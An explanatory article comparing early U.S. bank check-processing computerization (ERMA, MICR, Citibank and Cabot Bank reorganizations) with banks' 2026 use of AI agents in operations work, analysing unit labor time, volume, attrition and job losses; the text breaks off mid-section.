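# What early bank computerization can teach forecasters of AI agents in operations work

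## How banks processed checks, and what AI agents are now asked to do

Between the 1950s and the 1980s, U.S. banks moved check processing and customer account records from clerks to computers. This work was done in the back office, also called operations, which records, verifies and settles transactions away from customers. Government statisticians, researchers and bankers forecast at the time how computers would affect clerical jobs and productivity, and those forecasts can now be compared with the outcome. Banks are now giving some operations work to AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. Forecasters are again estimating the effect on jobs, and they can test their reasoning on the earlier case, though how good a test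 it is depends on how similar the two kinds of work are.

### One check around 1950

Suppose a Mr. Brown writes a $19 check to a neighborhood merchant. Bank of America, the largest bank in the world in 1950, later used this example to explain its first bookkeeping computer, so it can illustrate check processing before and after the computer. The merchant lists the check on a deposit slip with his other takings, writes down the total and hands the bundle to a teller at his own bank.

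The back office first proofed each batch, checking that the items added up to the total the depositor stated. The American Prospect (2003) describes a routine in which one clerk wrote down the amount of each check, and another added up the batch and compared the sum with the deposit slips. Ebersole's *Batch Or Block System*, part of an older banking textbook, describes an assistant who first sorted the items into checks on the bank itself, checks on other local banks, out-of-town checks and cash. The assistant then listed them on an adding machine in parallel columns, so one pass served for both proofing and a first sort.

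Mr. Brown banks elsewhere, so the merchant's bank had to send his check away for collection. Many banks used the Federal Reserve for this, since it could collect from hundreds of banks at once. Farber, on the New York Fed's economics blog, describes a film in which clerks sort checks by hand into a wooden rack, add them up on a machine and sort them again into canvas bins. Karl Skousen's doctoral thesis, *Adaptability of Electronic Procedures to Bank Data Processing* (1962), cites an estimate that checks drawn on other banks often made up 60 to 70 percent of the items a bank handled. The average check passed through two and a third banks, and people handled it ten to twenty times.

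At Mr. Brown's bank, a bookkeeper posted the check. Posting means entering a deposit or withdrawal in a customer's account and working out the new balance. Banks kept accounts in alphabetical order, so clerks first had to sort the checks the same way. The bookkeeper then pulled Mr. Brown's ledger card, slid it into a bookkeeping machine and entered the old balance and the $19. The machine, a descendant of the adding machine with some features of a typewriter, printed the new balance. A separate clerk often entered the same transactions again on a statement sheet, according to another old text, *Individual Ledgers*. The customer eventually received the statement with his paid checks.

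Someone also had to catch the exceptions, which are items the routine process cannot finish and a person must resolve, such as an overdraft or a stop-payment request (a customer's order not to pay a particular check). Resolving them could be very slow. Three researchers studied a large bank, which they called Cabot Bank, in the 1990s before it reorganized this work. According to The American Prospect, when a signature looked doubtful, a clerk found the customer's signature card, filled out a paper form and sent the form and check to a superior. They could go up three or four levels before anyone decided whether to pay. About 3 percent of Cabot's checks needed some kind of separate handling.

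### Why banks wanted a machine

Americans wrote about 3.5 billion checks a year before the Second World War, 8 billion in 1952 and 14 billion in 1961, by Skousen's figures. Banks could process more checks by hand only by adding clerks. In 1950 Bank of America took the problem to the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research laboratory. An experienced bookkeeper could post 245 accounts an hour, or about 2,000 in a working day, according to SRI's *Banking automation*, while the bank was gaining 23,000 checking accounts a month. Posting every new account daily would have required about a dozen more bookkeepers each month. Many accounts needed posting less often, but each new one still forced clerks to reshuffle the alphabetical files. Banks were closing their doors by 2 p.m. so staff could finish the day's proofing and posting.

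The clerks also kept leaving, so Bank of America could not count on an experienced staff. It had more than 2,300 bookkeepers in 1957, over 90 percent of them young women, and turnover in these jobs had been 78.1 percent the year before. At that rate, the bank would have to hire and train about 1,800 people a year to keep a staff of that size. In testimony to Congress quoted by Skousen, the bank's vice-president A. R. Zipf attributed most of the departures to marriage and other family reasons. According to the history article quoted in *Scanning And Sorting* (Smith 2021), drudgery also drove clerks away, and turnover reached 100 percent a year in some areas. Zipf was speaking at a hearing on automation, so he had some reason to prefer the family explanation.

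### What ERMA and MICR did

SRI's solution was ERMA (Electronic Recording Machine, Accounting), a computer for check bookkeeping. Bankers called this kind of office computing electronic data processing, or EDP. *What Is ERMA?* (1956), Bank of America's brochure on the laboratory prototype, follows Mr. Brown's $19 check through the machine. An operator keyed in the amount and dropped the check into a slot, where a reader read the account number from a magnetic code on the back. The machine then searched a rotating magnetic drum for Mr. Brown's balance and any stop-payment order or hold on his money. If nothing prevented payment, it subtracted $19, wrote the new balance over the old one and stored the details for transfer to magnetic tape.

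At the end of the day, the machine recalculated each active balance from the records on tape and compared the result with the balance on the drum. A sorter put the checks in account order in five passes, and a printer produced a daily list for the branch and a monthly statement for the customer.

When a check would overdraw an account, a warning light came on, the machine blocked the entry, and the ERMA office returned the check to the branch with a slip showing the balance. A branch officer decided whether to pay it. If the officer approved it, the check went back in a special envelope and a supervisor posted it using an override key. These "go-backs" had to reach the branch within a time limit. SMECC's *ERMA* reproduces an account in which General Electric, which won the contract to build the production machines, attributed a large part of the original ERMA's complexity to handling them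 quickly.

Operators could not key amounts as fast as the prototype could use them. The production machines, in use from 1959, got around this with magnetic ink character recognition (MICR), in which sorting machines read a line printed on the check. The ink contains iron oxide particles. The reader magnetizes them, and each digit's shape produces a different electrical signal. SRI had first tried optical reading, which worked in the laboratory, but on real checks, stamps and endorsements over the characters increased errors and rejects, according to SRI's *ERMA and MICR, the Origin of Electronic Banking*. Magnetic readers avoided this problem because they do not detect ordinary ink.

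Bank of America's 1963 guide for new staff describes the four parts of the line. The first identifies the bank. The second identifies the branch and account, with a check digit that exposes copying errors. The third is a code for the type of transaction (blank for a check, 5 for a deposit), and the fourth is the amount. The printer could put the first two parts on the check in advance, but nobody knew the amount until the customer wrote it, and the machines could not read handwriting. So a proof-machine operator at the branch read each check and keyed the amount and any code onto it in magnetic ink.

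The computer system needed a good deal of other handwork. Branch staff bundled checks into batches of up to 150 with a header card giving the total, and messengers drove them to the ERMA center in canvas bags each evening. Mail clerks there pulled out staples and turned every check to face the same way. Sorter operators then fed the checks through machines that read 750 a minute. Reconcilers took the items that the machines misread or could not read, traced the differences with an adding machine and a pencil, corrected them and sent them through again. Typists punched new names and addresses onto paper tape. In the morning the checks went back to the branches for filing, and under the 1956 procedure staff there still checked the signatures. Chase Manhattan's center in New York, which opened in 1963, ran 11 computers and eight sorters but needed 100 encoding machines, according to JPMorgan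 Chase's *A Pioneer in Banking Innovation*.

Computers took over posting, most of the sorting and the printing of statements. People still turned handwriting into something a machine could read, traced errors and decided how to handle exceptions.

### What banks give AI agents in 2026

Much of the work banks now give to AI agents comes from that second group of jobs. Someone gives a language model an instruction and access to tools, such as a search of the payment records or a form for entering corrections. The model produces a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text. This loop repeats until the model produces a finished result or passes the case to a person. An agent can start from an email or a scanned statement, whereas ERMA needed every check in one fixed format.

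*How Retail Banks Can Put AI Agents to Work* (Riemer, Pauly and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after decades of spending on bank software, people still reconcile information across systems, summarize what they find and route cases to whoever decides. The article is a joint project of the consulting firm BCG and OpenAI, which sells the models, so its claims about how much agents can take over deserve some caution. Its description of the manual work fits what banks report.

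Payment repair is probably the work most like the reconciler's job. A payment instruction arrives with a missing or invalid detail, the system rejects it, and someone finds the right detail and resubmits the payment. Payment work also includes sanctions checks, in which a bank must compare each payment with a list of prohibited names before sending it. In American Banker's *Finzly brings agentic AI to back-end payments processing*, Booshan Rengachari, chief executive of the software firm Finzly, put false positives at 98 percent of the results. His firm sells agents for the manual steps in payment processing, but if he is even roughly right, staff spend nearly all of this effort clearing legitimate payments.

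Banks are also trying agents on onboarding checks, which establish who a new client is and whether the bank may do business with them. Almazora (2026) reports in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* that Goldman Sachs is working with the AI company Anthropic to automate client vetting and onboarding, as well as the accounting for trades and transactions. In May 2026, Anthropic released agents for financial firms whose tasks include document work such as auditing statements. BNY, a large custody bank, gives each of its "digital employees" a system login, daily tasks and a human manager who trains it and checks the quality of its work. In a KPMG survey that Almazora cites, 51 percent of banks were piloting agents, though a pilot may cover very little of a bank's volume.

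Reconciliation, the comparison of two records of the same transactions to find and explain differences, supplies an example that one can follow step by step. Scotiabank produced reconciliation reports for clients, and a single report could take up to 20 hours, a panelist named Loos said at the 2025 Sibos banking conference, as Technology Record's *AI agents help banks unlock the power of data* reports. The raw data arrived without separate fields that staff could adjust, and the bank struggled to tell clients how to fix their problems. In the new process:

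1. The project team supplies a small set of rules and a store of reference data.
2. The agent cleans the incoming data.
3. It arranges the data into a structure that the different systems can exchange.
4. It matches the data.
5. It writes the report for the client.

Steps 2 and 3 give Scotiabank clean input, as magnetic ink did for ERMA, but by a nearly opposite method. Bank of America changed the checks before customers wrote on them. The Scotiabank agent takes the data as it comes and works out the structure afterward. Scotiabank doesn't have to change its clients' habits, but the agent can get the structure wrong, so someone has to catch its errors.

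The comparison is weaker on the size of each item. Banks processed millions of nearly identical checks, each needing a little labor from many people. A reconciliation report or a new client's file may take hours, and no two are quite alike. Savings per check and savings per report are therefore hard to compare until both are expressed in the same terms.

### Volume, labor per item and staff

The common terms come from a simple identity:

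staff = volume × unit labor time ÷ hours per worker

Volume is the number of items a department processes in a year. Unit labor time is the hours of human work per item, including corrections and supervision. Hours per worker is the number of hours one full-time employee works in a year. A hypothetical bank that processes 12 million items a year at one minute of labor each, with employees who each work 2,000 hours a year, would need 100 full-time employees.

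| | Items a year | Labor per item | Total hours | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 12 million | 60 seconds | 200,000 | 100 |
| Unit labor time halves | 12 million | 30 seconds | 100,000 | 50 |
| Volume then doubles | 24 million | 30 seconds | 200,000 | 100 |

The bank still has 100 people at the end, but each now handles twice as many items. Actual check volume grew on a similar scale, rising 75 percent nationally between 1952 and 1961. A bank whose volume grew at that rate had to cut labor time per item by 43 percent to avoid adding staff.

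Savings in unit labor time are easy to overestimate because people tend to quote the speed of the machine. ERMA posted 33,000 accounts an hour against a bookkeeper's 245, about 135 times as fast. But posting was only part of the labor in processing a check. Suppose it took 24 of the invented bank's 60 seconds. A machine that removed all of it would cut unit labor time by 40 percent, and if keying amounts in magnetic ink and tracing rejects then added 6 seconds, the saving would shrink to 30 percent. Likewise, if an agent writes a report in minutes but an employee must then spend an hour reviewing it, that hour has to be subtracted from the labor saved.

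The identity can show where two forecasters disagree, but it is true by definition and can't produce a forecast by itself. One forecaster may expect a larger cut in unit labor time, while the other expects more growth in volume. The two terms can also move together, since a bank that processes items more cheaply may take on more of them. Loos described the gain at Scotiabank as being able to scale work that had been extremely manual, which is a statement about volume. If the agent halved the labor in each report and the bank then produced twice as many, the same number of people would be doing the work. The following sections use the identity to compare what happened to unit labor time, volume and staff in check processing and with AI agents.

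## Work the machines removed, and how staff numbers fell

Bank of America introduced ERMA in 1955. According to Time's *Friend ERMA*, nine operators with one machine could do all the bookkeeping for 50,000 checking accounts and replace 50 workers, which would be a cut of 82 percent. Banks that installed computers over the next ten years usually cut the staff doing this work by only 40 to 50 percent.

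Part of the gap arises because Time counted only the nine people who fed in checks and keyed amounts for a laboratory prototype. A working system would also need reconcilers, maintenance engineers and branch staff. Time's figure of 50 is also hard to check. At SRI's rate of about 2,000 accounts a day each, 25 experienced bookkeepers could have posted all 50,000 accounts daily, so the 50 presumably includes sorting, filing and statement work. Going from 25 bookkeepers to nine operators would be a cut of only 64 percent.

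### Gross and net savings at one bank

Gross labor saving is the work that automation takes out of a task. Net labor saving is that amount minus the new work that automation creates. Federal statisticians reported a case in the mid-1960s that allows both calculations. A bank with many branches had 600 bookkeepers when it began converting to computers. Within 18 months it had 150, and its data-processing staff had grown to 122.

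| | Start of conversion | Within 18 months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 600 | 150 | −450 (75%) |
| Data-processing staff | 0 | 122 | +122 |
| Total | 600 | 272 | −328 (55%) |

The new jobs offset 122 of the 450 that disappeared, or 27 percent of the gross saving. Counting only the bookkeeping jobs that disappeared would have overstated the bank's saving by more than a third.

Check volume was also growing, by 5.5 percent a year at the Federal Reserve between 1957 and 1964. If this bank's volume grew at the same rate, it was handling about 8 percent more checks at the end of the 18 months, and its labor time per check had fallen by 58 percent, slightly more than its staff. But the figure of 122 may be too low, since a count of data-processing staff could easily miss the branch employees who keyed amounts in magnetic ink. Nearly all the jobs that disappeared were in the branches,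 while most of the new ones were at the data center.

The usual net staff reduction of 40 to 50 percent applied only to the operations a bank had computerized, while total bank employment kept growing. Even in the computerized operations, the usual reduction was only half to three-fifths of the 82 percent that Time's figures implied.

A simpler machine, the electronic bookkeeping machine or "tronic," could do a good part of this. It kept the old balance on magnetic strips on the back of the ledger card, so the bookkeeper keyed only the account number and the amount. It needed 33 to 50 percent fewer staff than a conventional machine. About 3,000 banks, most of them small, had installed tronics by the mid-1960s. The ranges for tronics and computers are not strictly comparable, because one covers bookkeepers and the other a whole operation. Still, a computer would have saved a bank much less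 labor when compared with a tronic than when compared with a conventional machine. Forecasters can likewise overstate the labor an AI agent would save if they compare it with fully manual work, because a bank may have ordinary software that could do part of the job.

### The 2,500 bookkeepers at Bank of America

Olga Pantelidou gave a much larger figure for Bank of America itself. In the abstract of a paper on ERMA and the bank's branch network, she wrote that the system replaced 2,500 bookkeepers. She drew mainly on archives at the University of Minnesota, but the abstract has no specific source for this number.

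The figure can't be a count of people the bank dismissed. It is slightly more than the bank's entire bookkeeping staff in 1957, but the bank was adding accounts quickly, and its bookkeeping staff could well have grown to that number before the last branches converted. The figure may also be an estimate of how many bookkeepers the bank would have needed without ERMA. Either way, it is a gross figure, before subtracting the staff of the ERMA centers. If Bank of America's staff had changed in the same proportions as the 600-bookkeeper bank's, its 2,500 bookkeepers would have fallen to 625, it would have added about 510 data-processing staff, and the net loss would have been about 1,370 jobs.

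### Why there were few layoffs

Banks could often make cuts of this size without laying people off, because so many bookkeepers were leaving anyway. A bank only had to stop replacing them. Employers call this attrition, and a simple formula gives its speed:

share remaining = (1 − turnover)^years

Turnover here is the share of the staff who leave in a year. With turnover of 30 percent and no hiring, a department of 100 people has 70 left after one year and 49 after two. To reach a cut of 55 percent, the department must fall to 45 people:

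years = ln(0.45) ÷ ln(0.70) ≈ 2.2

This is a little optimistic because it holds only if the surplus bookkeepers move into the new computer jobs, so that attrition has to cover just the net cut. If the bank fills those jobs with other people, attrition has to cover the gross cut of 75 percent, which takes 3.9 years at the same turnover.

Bookkeepers at some banks left much faster than this. At one large statewide bank, with more than 150 branches, a bookkeeper took two months to train and stayed eight or nine months on average. The annual formula doesn't work here because more people leave in a year than the department employs at any one time, so a monthly calculation works better. With an average stay of eight and a half months, about 12 percent of the staff leave each month. At that rate, attrition alone would cut staff by 55 percent in a little over six months and by 75 percent in about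 eleven, well within the 18 months the 600-bookkeeper bank needed for its conversion. The statewide bank's difficulty would have been keeping enough bookkeepers until the computer was ready.

The formula applies one rate to everybody, but the people most likely to leave go first. Those who remain tend to be older, with longer service, and leave more slowly, so the last part of a cut takes longer than the formula predicts.

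### What happened to employees in 20 offices

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) followed individual employees through this kind of change. Its study, Weinberg (1960), *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation*, covered 20 private offices that had been running large computers for at least a year by mid-1957. Seven belonged to insurance companies, and the others to industries such as utilities, airlines, chemicals and steel. Banking was not among the industries listed. BLS staff interviewed managers and union officials and took the figures from personnel records.

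The main analysis covered 2,808 people in 18 of the offices, all in units whose tasks moved to the computer. The BLS compared each person's job six months before the installation with their job a year after it.

| One year after installation | All | Under 45 | 45 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same position | 53% | 49% | 68% |
| New position, same unit | 20% | 21% | 14% |
| Transferred to another unit | 12% | 12% | 10% |
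| Left the company | 15% | 18% | 7% |

Employment in these units fell by about 25 percent, but the companies laid off only nine people. As the table shows, 427 employees left and 331 transferred out, together 27 percent of the starting group. Departures therefore account for a little over half of the reduction and transfers for the rest. Attrition alone would have been too slow, because a loss of 15 percent over 18 months is about 10 percent a year, and at that rate a 25 percent cut takes more than two and a half years.

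The companies worked hard to avoid layoffs. The changeover took nearly three years on average, which gave them time to plan. Many reduced hiring in advance, and some scheduled overtime or took on temporary staff to cover the gap. One moved a tabulating-machine operator with 23 years' service to a routine clerical job several grades lower at the same salary. An insurance company assigned young women, and men likely to be drafted, to the units it planned to computerize next because it expected them to leave.

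Older employees had more job security than younger ones but were promoted less often. None of the nine people laid off was 45 or over, and the older group changed jobs less often, partly because union contracts and company policies favored long service. Companies promoted 19 percent of the older employees who stayed, compared with 35 percent of the younger ones. Weinberg pointed out that many older employees were probably already near the top of their pay grades, so some of this difference would have existed without a computer.

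Very few employees of any age moved into the new work. Of the 915 people in computer jobs at the 20 offices, only 52, about 6 percent, came from units the computer had affected, and six of those were 45 or over. More than 80 percent of the 915 came from elsewhere in the same offices, and the typical recruit for programming was a man between 25 and 34 with some college education. The gross cut is therefore often the better guide to how many people must find another job. The 122 new jobs at the 600-bookkeeper bank reduced its saving, but they may have helped few of its bookkeepers.

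There are several reasons not to apply the 25 percent to banks. All but one of these offices had already mechanized the work with punched cards, so the computer had less labor to remove than in a bank where bookkeepers posted accounts one by one. The units were also small, averaging about 5 percent of office employment, which made transfers easy. Weinberg had no control group, and he warned that some adjustments came more than a year after installation. He also noted that these were prosperous years and that people might quit less readily in a recession. At one company whose business later shrank, some affected employees lost their jobs at the end of 1958.

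The study also reports that one insurance office had needed four days to process 141,000 premium bills. With the computer it processed 200,000 in two days, so the time per bill fell by about 65 percent. But this was elapsed time, not staff time, and Weinberg had no measure of whether output per hour had risen across a whole office.

Total employment did not fall in most of the offices. In the 17 with figures, it rose 7 percent between the end of 1953 and the end of 1957, while clerical employment nationally rose about 15 percent. Much of the computer's effect may therefore have been that these companies hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, although the offices and the national figure cover different mixes of industries.

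### What banks report about AI agents

The figures that banks have published on AI agents are mostly headcounts, targets and forecasts. Calculating a gross and a net saving, as one can for the 600 bookkeepers, requires the hours a task took before an agent was given it, the hours it took afterward, and the hours people now spend checking the agent. None of the figures below includes all three.

In October 2026 Barclays announced 5,000 job cuts, about 5 percent of its workforce, and £1.1 billion of gross efficiency savings for the following year, according to *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026). It had already made 1,000 of the cuts. The savings come to £220,000 per job, much more than most support jobs are likely to cost, so a good deal of the money must come from elsewhere. Carsten Maple, a professor of cyber systems engineering at the University of Warwick, told Cameron that it would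 be a mistake to attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI, because Barclays was also cutting costs and modernizing its technology more generally. The bank's chief executive called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake," and the union Unite accused the bank of using AI as an excuse.

According to *AI’s impact on operations has been brutally efficient* (Toulon, 2026), Marianne Lake, who then ran JPMorgan's consumer bank, told investors in May 2025 that she expected operations headcount to fall by about 10 percent over five years. She called this forecast conservative. Because it covers headcount, it already accounts for growth in volume. If the number of items grew by 5 percent a year, a 10 percent fall in staff would require a 29 percent cut in labor time per item. The forecast could therefore be consistent with AI having quite a large effect on the labor each item needs.

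Six large U.S. banks, including JPMorgan, had together shed about 15,000 employees by April 2026, and all six partly credited AI. That figure is the net change in headcount from all causes.

Agents are also visibly creating new work, though nobody seems to have measured how much. BNY's "digital employees" now check that the names and destinations in payment instructions are right before the money moves. The time their human managers spend training and checking them counts as added work, like that of the 122 data-processing staff, and so does new audit and security work.

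In a survey of 206 bank executives, described in American Banker's *Bankers say AI is not eating jobs, yet* (2026), 28 percent said that AI was producing efficiency gains and only 3 percent said that it had led to workforce reductions. Executives can honestly give both answers, because a bank can use the savings to process more items or avoid hiring. But they also have reasons not to be candid. Toulon reports that Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, said in December 2025 that most of his peers were reluctant to talk openly about AI and headcount. A bank that is cutting costs for other reasons may be tempted to credit AI, which makes a cut sound like progress. So a bank's own explanation for a job cut is weak evidence of whether AI caused it. The same doubt applies to the economy-wide count that Cameron cites, in which employers had mentioned AI in 21 percent of the job cuts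 they announced in 2026 through September.

### Hiring freezes and entry-level jobs

If agents follow the pattern of the 1950s offices, they should reduce hiring before they lead to layoffs, and there are signs of this. JPMorgan's chief financial officer said in October 2025 that managers had instructions to avoid hiring as the bank introduced AI, according to Fortune (2026). The same month, Goldman Sachs told employees that it would "constrain headcount growth" and lay off a limited number of people. Crosman (2026) reported in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* that by July 2026 banks were freezing hiring in some areas as they deployed more AI.

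Headcounts changed more slowly than the instructions. Fortune (2025) found that Bank of America had four fewer employees in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. JPMorgan had 2,000 more, over a third of them in corporate operations. Goldman Sachs had about 1,800 more, despite several rounds of layoffs.

Some hiring freezes have nothing to do with AI. A London headhunter told Butcher, in *Reports of hiring freezes at top banks are circulating*, that banks routinely restrict offers from mid-October. The report concerned a trading job, and the bank at its center denied having a freeze. A freeze caused by agents should continue into the new year and be tightest in departments where agents do the work. We can't establish either from a report of a freeze in November.

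Some evidence seems to point the other way. *The biggest AI spenders are hiring more, too* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the companies that deploy AI the most are generally recruiting more people. This may only mean that growing companies have money for both AI and new staff. The 17 offices in Weinberg's study also grew while they computerized, but by less than clerical employment elsewhere, possibly because of the computer. Finding an effect of agents would require comparing a bank's hiring with what it would have been without them, which is much harder than counting its staff.

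The reports are worse for people starting out. Fortune (2026) reported in June that banks are cutting their classes of junior analysts by as much as two-thirds and offering fewer entry-level roles. PYMNTS's *Bank Workers Feel Unmoored as CEOs Talk AI-Related Cuts* (2026) summarizes the same Bloomberg reporting, so the two articles are one piece of evidence. Junior analysts don't do back-office work either, but a bank that shrinks an operations department by attrition would also close entry-level jobs.

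These reports cannot separate the effect of AI from that of a weak market for deals or earlier overhiring. Payroll records could help if researchers used them to follow young recruits in the tasks that agents now do and compare them with young recruits in other jobs at the same banks. The date hiring began to fall would also matter, since a decline that started before a bank had working agents needs another cause.

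Shrinking by attrition hurts the newcomers a bank would otherwise have hired. In the mid-1960s, the federal statisticians who described the 600 bookkeepers expected that insurance might stop offering women many entry-level jobs. An office could truthfully report no layoffs while a job that young women had relied on was disappearing.

### Whether lower turnover makes layoffs likelier

Operations staff today probably leave much less often than Bank of America's bookkeepers did, and the formula gives the time that a cut then takes if the bank hires nobody:

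| Cut in staff | 10% turnover | 20% turnover | 30% turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 25% | 2.7 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 55% | 7.6 years | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |

Lower turnover makes layoffs more likely when a bank cuts deeply, but it matters much less for the cuts banks have announced so far. JPMorgan's 10 percent cut over five years is about 2 percent a year, and almost any department loses more people than that through turnover. Barclays is cutting 5 percent of its workforce, which is about six months of departures at 10 percent annual turnover.

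The bank-wide rate at which people leave can mislead, though, because they don't necessarily leave the jobs a bank wants to remove. Barclays said that 60 percent of its cuts would be in support functions, and that its UK business would be most affected. Citi's cuts in 2026 fell heavily on San Antonio, Tucson and Tampa, according to Toulon, who expects offshore centers in countries such as India and Poland to be among the hardest hit. Where a bank has put one kind of work in one city, it has few other jobs there to offer. One company in Weinberg's study offered about 30 employees a transfer to another city, and only a quarter accepted.

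Transfers may also be harder now because banks are trying agents in payments, client onboarding, reconciliation and software development at the same time, so the departments that would once have taken surplus staff may be shrinking too. The 1950s computers affected about one office employee in twenty, and the rest of the office could absorb those who had to move. If many banks freeze hiring together, their employees will also have fewer jobs to move to and will quit less often. Attrition would then slow just when banks were relying on it, as Weinberg suspected it would in a recession.

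Employers have a legal reason to prefer attrition to layoffs. David Parsons, an employment lawyer quoted by PYMNTS, sees "huge discrimination risks" if a bank's layoffs fall on mostly female administrative staff or on large numbers of junior workers. But the law may also rule out some of the old ways of avoiding layoffs. A company today could hardly defend placing young women in units due to be automated because it expected them to leave.

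The speed of a staff cut matters as much as its size. Suppose a bank used agents to cut a department by 55 percent in 18 months, as the 600-bookkeeper bank did with computers. At 10 percent annual turnover, about 15 percent of the staff would leave on their own in that time. The bank would have to transfer or dismiss another 40 percent.

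## Reorganizing the work around the machine

The bank that went from 600 bookkeepers to 150 also moved its bookkeeping from the branches to a data center. Economists call this a complementary reorganization, meaning a change in jobs, workflow or location that a technology needs to produce its benefits. Banks could reorganize in very different ways around the same machine, and the choice affected how much labor they saved.

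### Bank of America's ERMA centers

At ERMA's speed, posting for a branch with 5,000 accounts would have taken about nine minutes a day. Sorting and printing took longer, but no single branch could have kept the machine busy. Bank of America therefore moved the bookkeeping out of the branches. Pantelidou describes pairs of ERMAs in centers throughout California, which formed a new layer between the bank's administration and its branches. Checks had to reach a center in the evening and be back by morning, which is probably why the bank built many centers instead of one.

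A new branch still had to prepare its checks for the center, but it no longer needed its own bookkeepers. Pantelidou argues that this allowed the bank to expand again after bookkeeping had nearly halted branch growth, and she counts 238 new branches. The whole bank now also had access to what a local banker had known personally about a customer. California's population was booming, so Bank of America would surely have opened some of these branches anyway and hired more clerks. Still, the centers probably helped volume grow as well as cutting labor time per unit.

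Not every bank had to move its work. The tronic saved a lot of labor while leaving the bookkeeper at the same desk with the same ledger cards. For a small bank, a machine that fit the existing job was often the sensible choice.

### Citibank's back office in the 1970s

Citibank, called First National City Bank until 1976, tried two designs within a few years. John Reed, later its chairman, was running the back office by 1971. In Euromoney's *The bankers that define the decades*, he recalls that the work then meant sorting checks, reading the routing orders and dropping the checks into pockets for distribution. He wanted modern computers to do more of it, which required his staff to write new machine code. Other bankers avoided operations jobs, which Reed calls "passports to nowhere."

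EDP Analyzer's *Distributed Systems and the End User* (1976) reports that Citibank had divided its operations by function, so that a single Item Processing Division prepared all checks, debits and credits for the checking-account system. Most banks were organized this way. The evidence from the period therefore only partly supports the common description of this first phase as running the back office like a factory, since the same description would fit Citibank's competitors. If Citibank's approach was distinctive, the difference must have been in how hard Reed's managers pushed.

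They seem to have pushed very hard. By August 1971 a manager named Bob White was pressing for changes in the first steps of checking-account processing, and in September there was a "blowup." Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later had to explain the blowup and judge what the managers should have done differently (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Class 8*, 2005). For MIT OpenCourseWare's *Class 7* (2005), they compared the plan with the ideas of Michael Hammer, a management writer who in 1990 urged companies to redesign their processes instead of automating the ones they had.

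The second design organized the work around customers. By 1976 Citibank had replaced the functional divisions with 42 segments, six of them for checking accounts. Each segment served a market such as retail customers, companies or governments, and its manager controlled the whole production process, including the data processing. From 1974 the bank moved work from its large central computers to minicomputers in the segments. Bank officers told EDP Analyzer that staff had to meet a large machine's schedules, so that "people efficiency is sacrificed in the name of machine efficiency." They also worried about fraud, because they couldn't be sure that one program on a shared computer would never interfere with another.

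The officers said that processing cost no more in 1976 than in 1970, with twice as many transactions, so the cost per transaction had halved. Consumer prices rose by nearly half over those years, so the real cost per transaction fell by about two-thirds. The officers credited the segments with most of the savings. But Citibank began moving work to minicomputers only in 1974, so the move can't explain earlier savings. The officers were also judging their own decision. Turner (1985), in *The Organization of Work with Integrated Office Systems*, warned of this bias because the developers of office systems often evaluated them too.

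According to Time's *Technology's dazzling breakthroughs shake up the white-collar world*, 50 people at terminals in Citibank's international money transfer department did work that had taken 430 people in 1970, a cut of 88 percent. This is a gross figure because it leaves out the people who built and maintained the system.

EDP Analyzer compared Citibank with a large manufacturer that had done the opposite. The manufacturer combined about 65 data-processing locations into one center, and in three years its direct operating expenses for computer equipment fell by more than half while its workload grew by over 20 percent. EDP Analyzer's explanation was that in both companies the managers who needed the results had gained control over the resources. But any thorough review of an old process might find waste, or companies with disappointing results might not have volunteered for the article.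 Citibank's design also had drawbacks that appeared later. In the late 1990s, American Banker reported that Citibank's parent, Citicorp, was in the middle of an 18-month restructuring of its back office and wanted common systems in every region.

### One machine in two departments of Cabot Bank

Citibank changed its computers and its organization together, so its figures do not show how much each change contributed. The most detailed measurements come from Cabot Bank, which made its changes between 1994 and 1999. By then MICR was more than thirty years old, but the bank was still moving the same work from clerks to machines. *Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002) compares two departments at the bank where managers responded to the same technology by reorganizing work in opposite ways.

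The researchers began their fieldwork in April 1998 and continued for about 15 months. They interviewed hourly workers, supervisors and managers in 25 sessions of up to two hours, deliberately including six people with more than 20 years in the departments and six fairly new hires. They also watched the work for about ten hours in each department. Senior managers gave them wage and labor productivity records. The wage records matched what employees remembered, but the researchers could not independently check the productivity figures.

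The technology was check imaging. As a check passed through the sorting machine, a camera photographed both sides and stored the pictures on a central computer, where any authorized employee could see them. Optical character recognition (OCR) software then tried to read the amount from the picture.

**Deposit processing.** On the first floor, proof-machine operators had handled each deposit from start to finish. They removed staples, turned the checks to face the same way, keyed in and added up the amounts, and looked for the error if the total was wrong. Following the equipment vendor's template, the bank split this job into three, and the computer took over the easy part of the keying.

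| Task | Who did it in 1998 | Staff per million checks | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove staples, face checks the same way | Check preparers | 16 | $9.51 |
| Key in clear amounts | Computer | 0 | n/a |
| Decipher and key unclear amounts | Keyers | 15 | $10 plus bonus |
| Find errors and balance the deposit | Image balancers | 22 | $11.00 |
| All tasks | | 53 | |

In 1988 the bank had needed 67 proof-machine operators per million checks, paid $10.03 an hour in 1998 dollars. Staff per check therefore fell by 21 percent. By 1999 the software was reading 57 percent of the amounts, but reading amounts was only part of the operators' job, and the remaining hard-to-read checks took the most time.

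The study gives two sets of dates for this gain. The staffing figures compare 1988 with 1998, while a note gives the same gain as a 27 percent rise in output per worker between 1994 and 1999. Both can be right only if little changed between 1988 and 1994, which is plausible because long-serving employees said the work had been stable for decades.

Nightly volume in the department rose from 1 million to 2.8 million checks over the ten years, mostly because the bank was buying other banks. Staff rose from 67 to 148. At the old number of checks per person, the department would have needed 188 people, so the new system removed the need for about 40 more jobs, without any layoffs.

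**Exceptions processing.** On the second floor, clerks specialized by type of problem. A customer short of cash might write several checks and then stop payment on them. A single large check could then go to three clerks, one each for the overdraft, the stop-payment order and the signature. Each had to find the check in a large box, and none saw the whole problem. The customer could be mistakenly charged two fees, and the branch had nobody to call about it.

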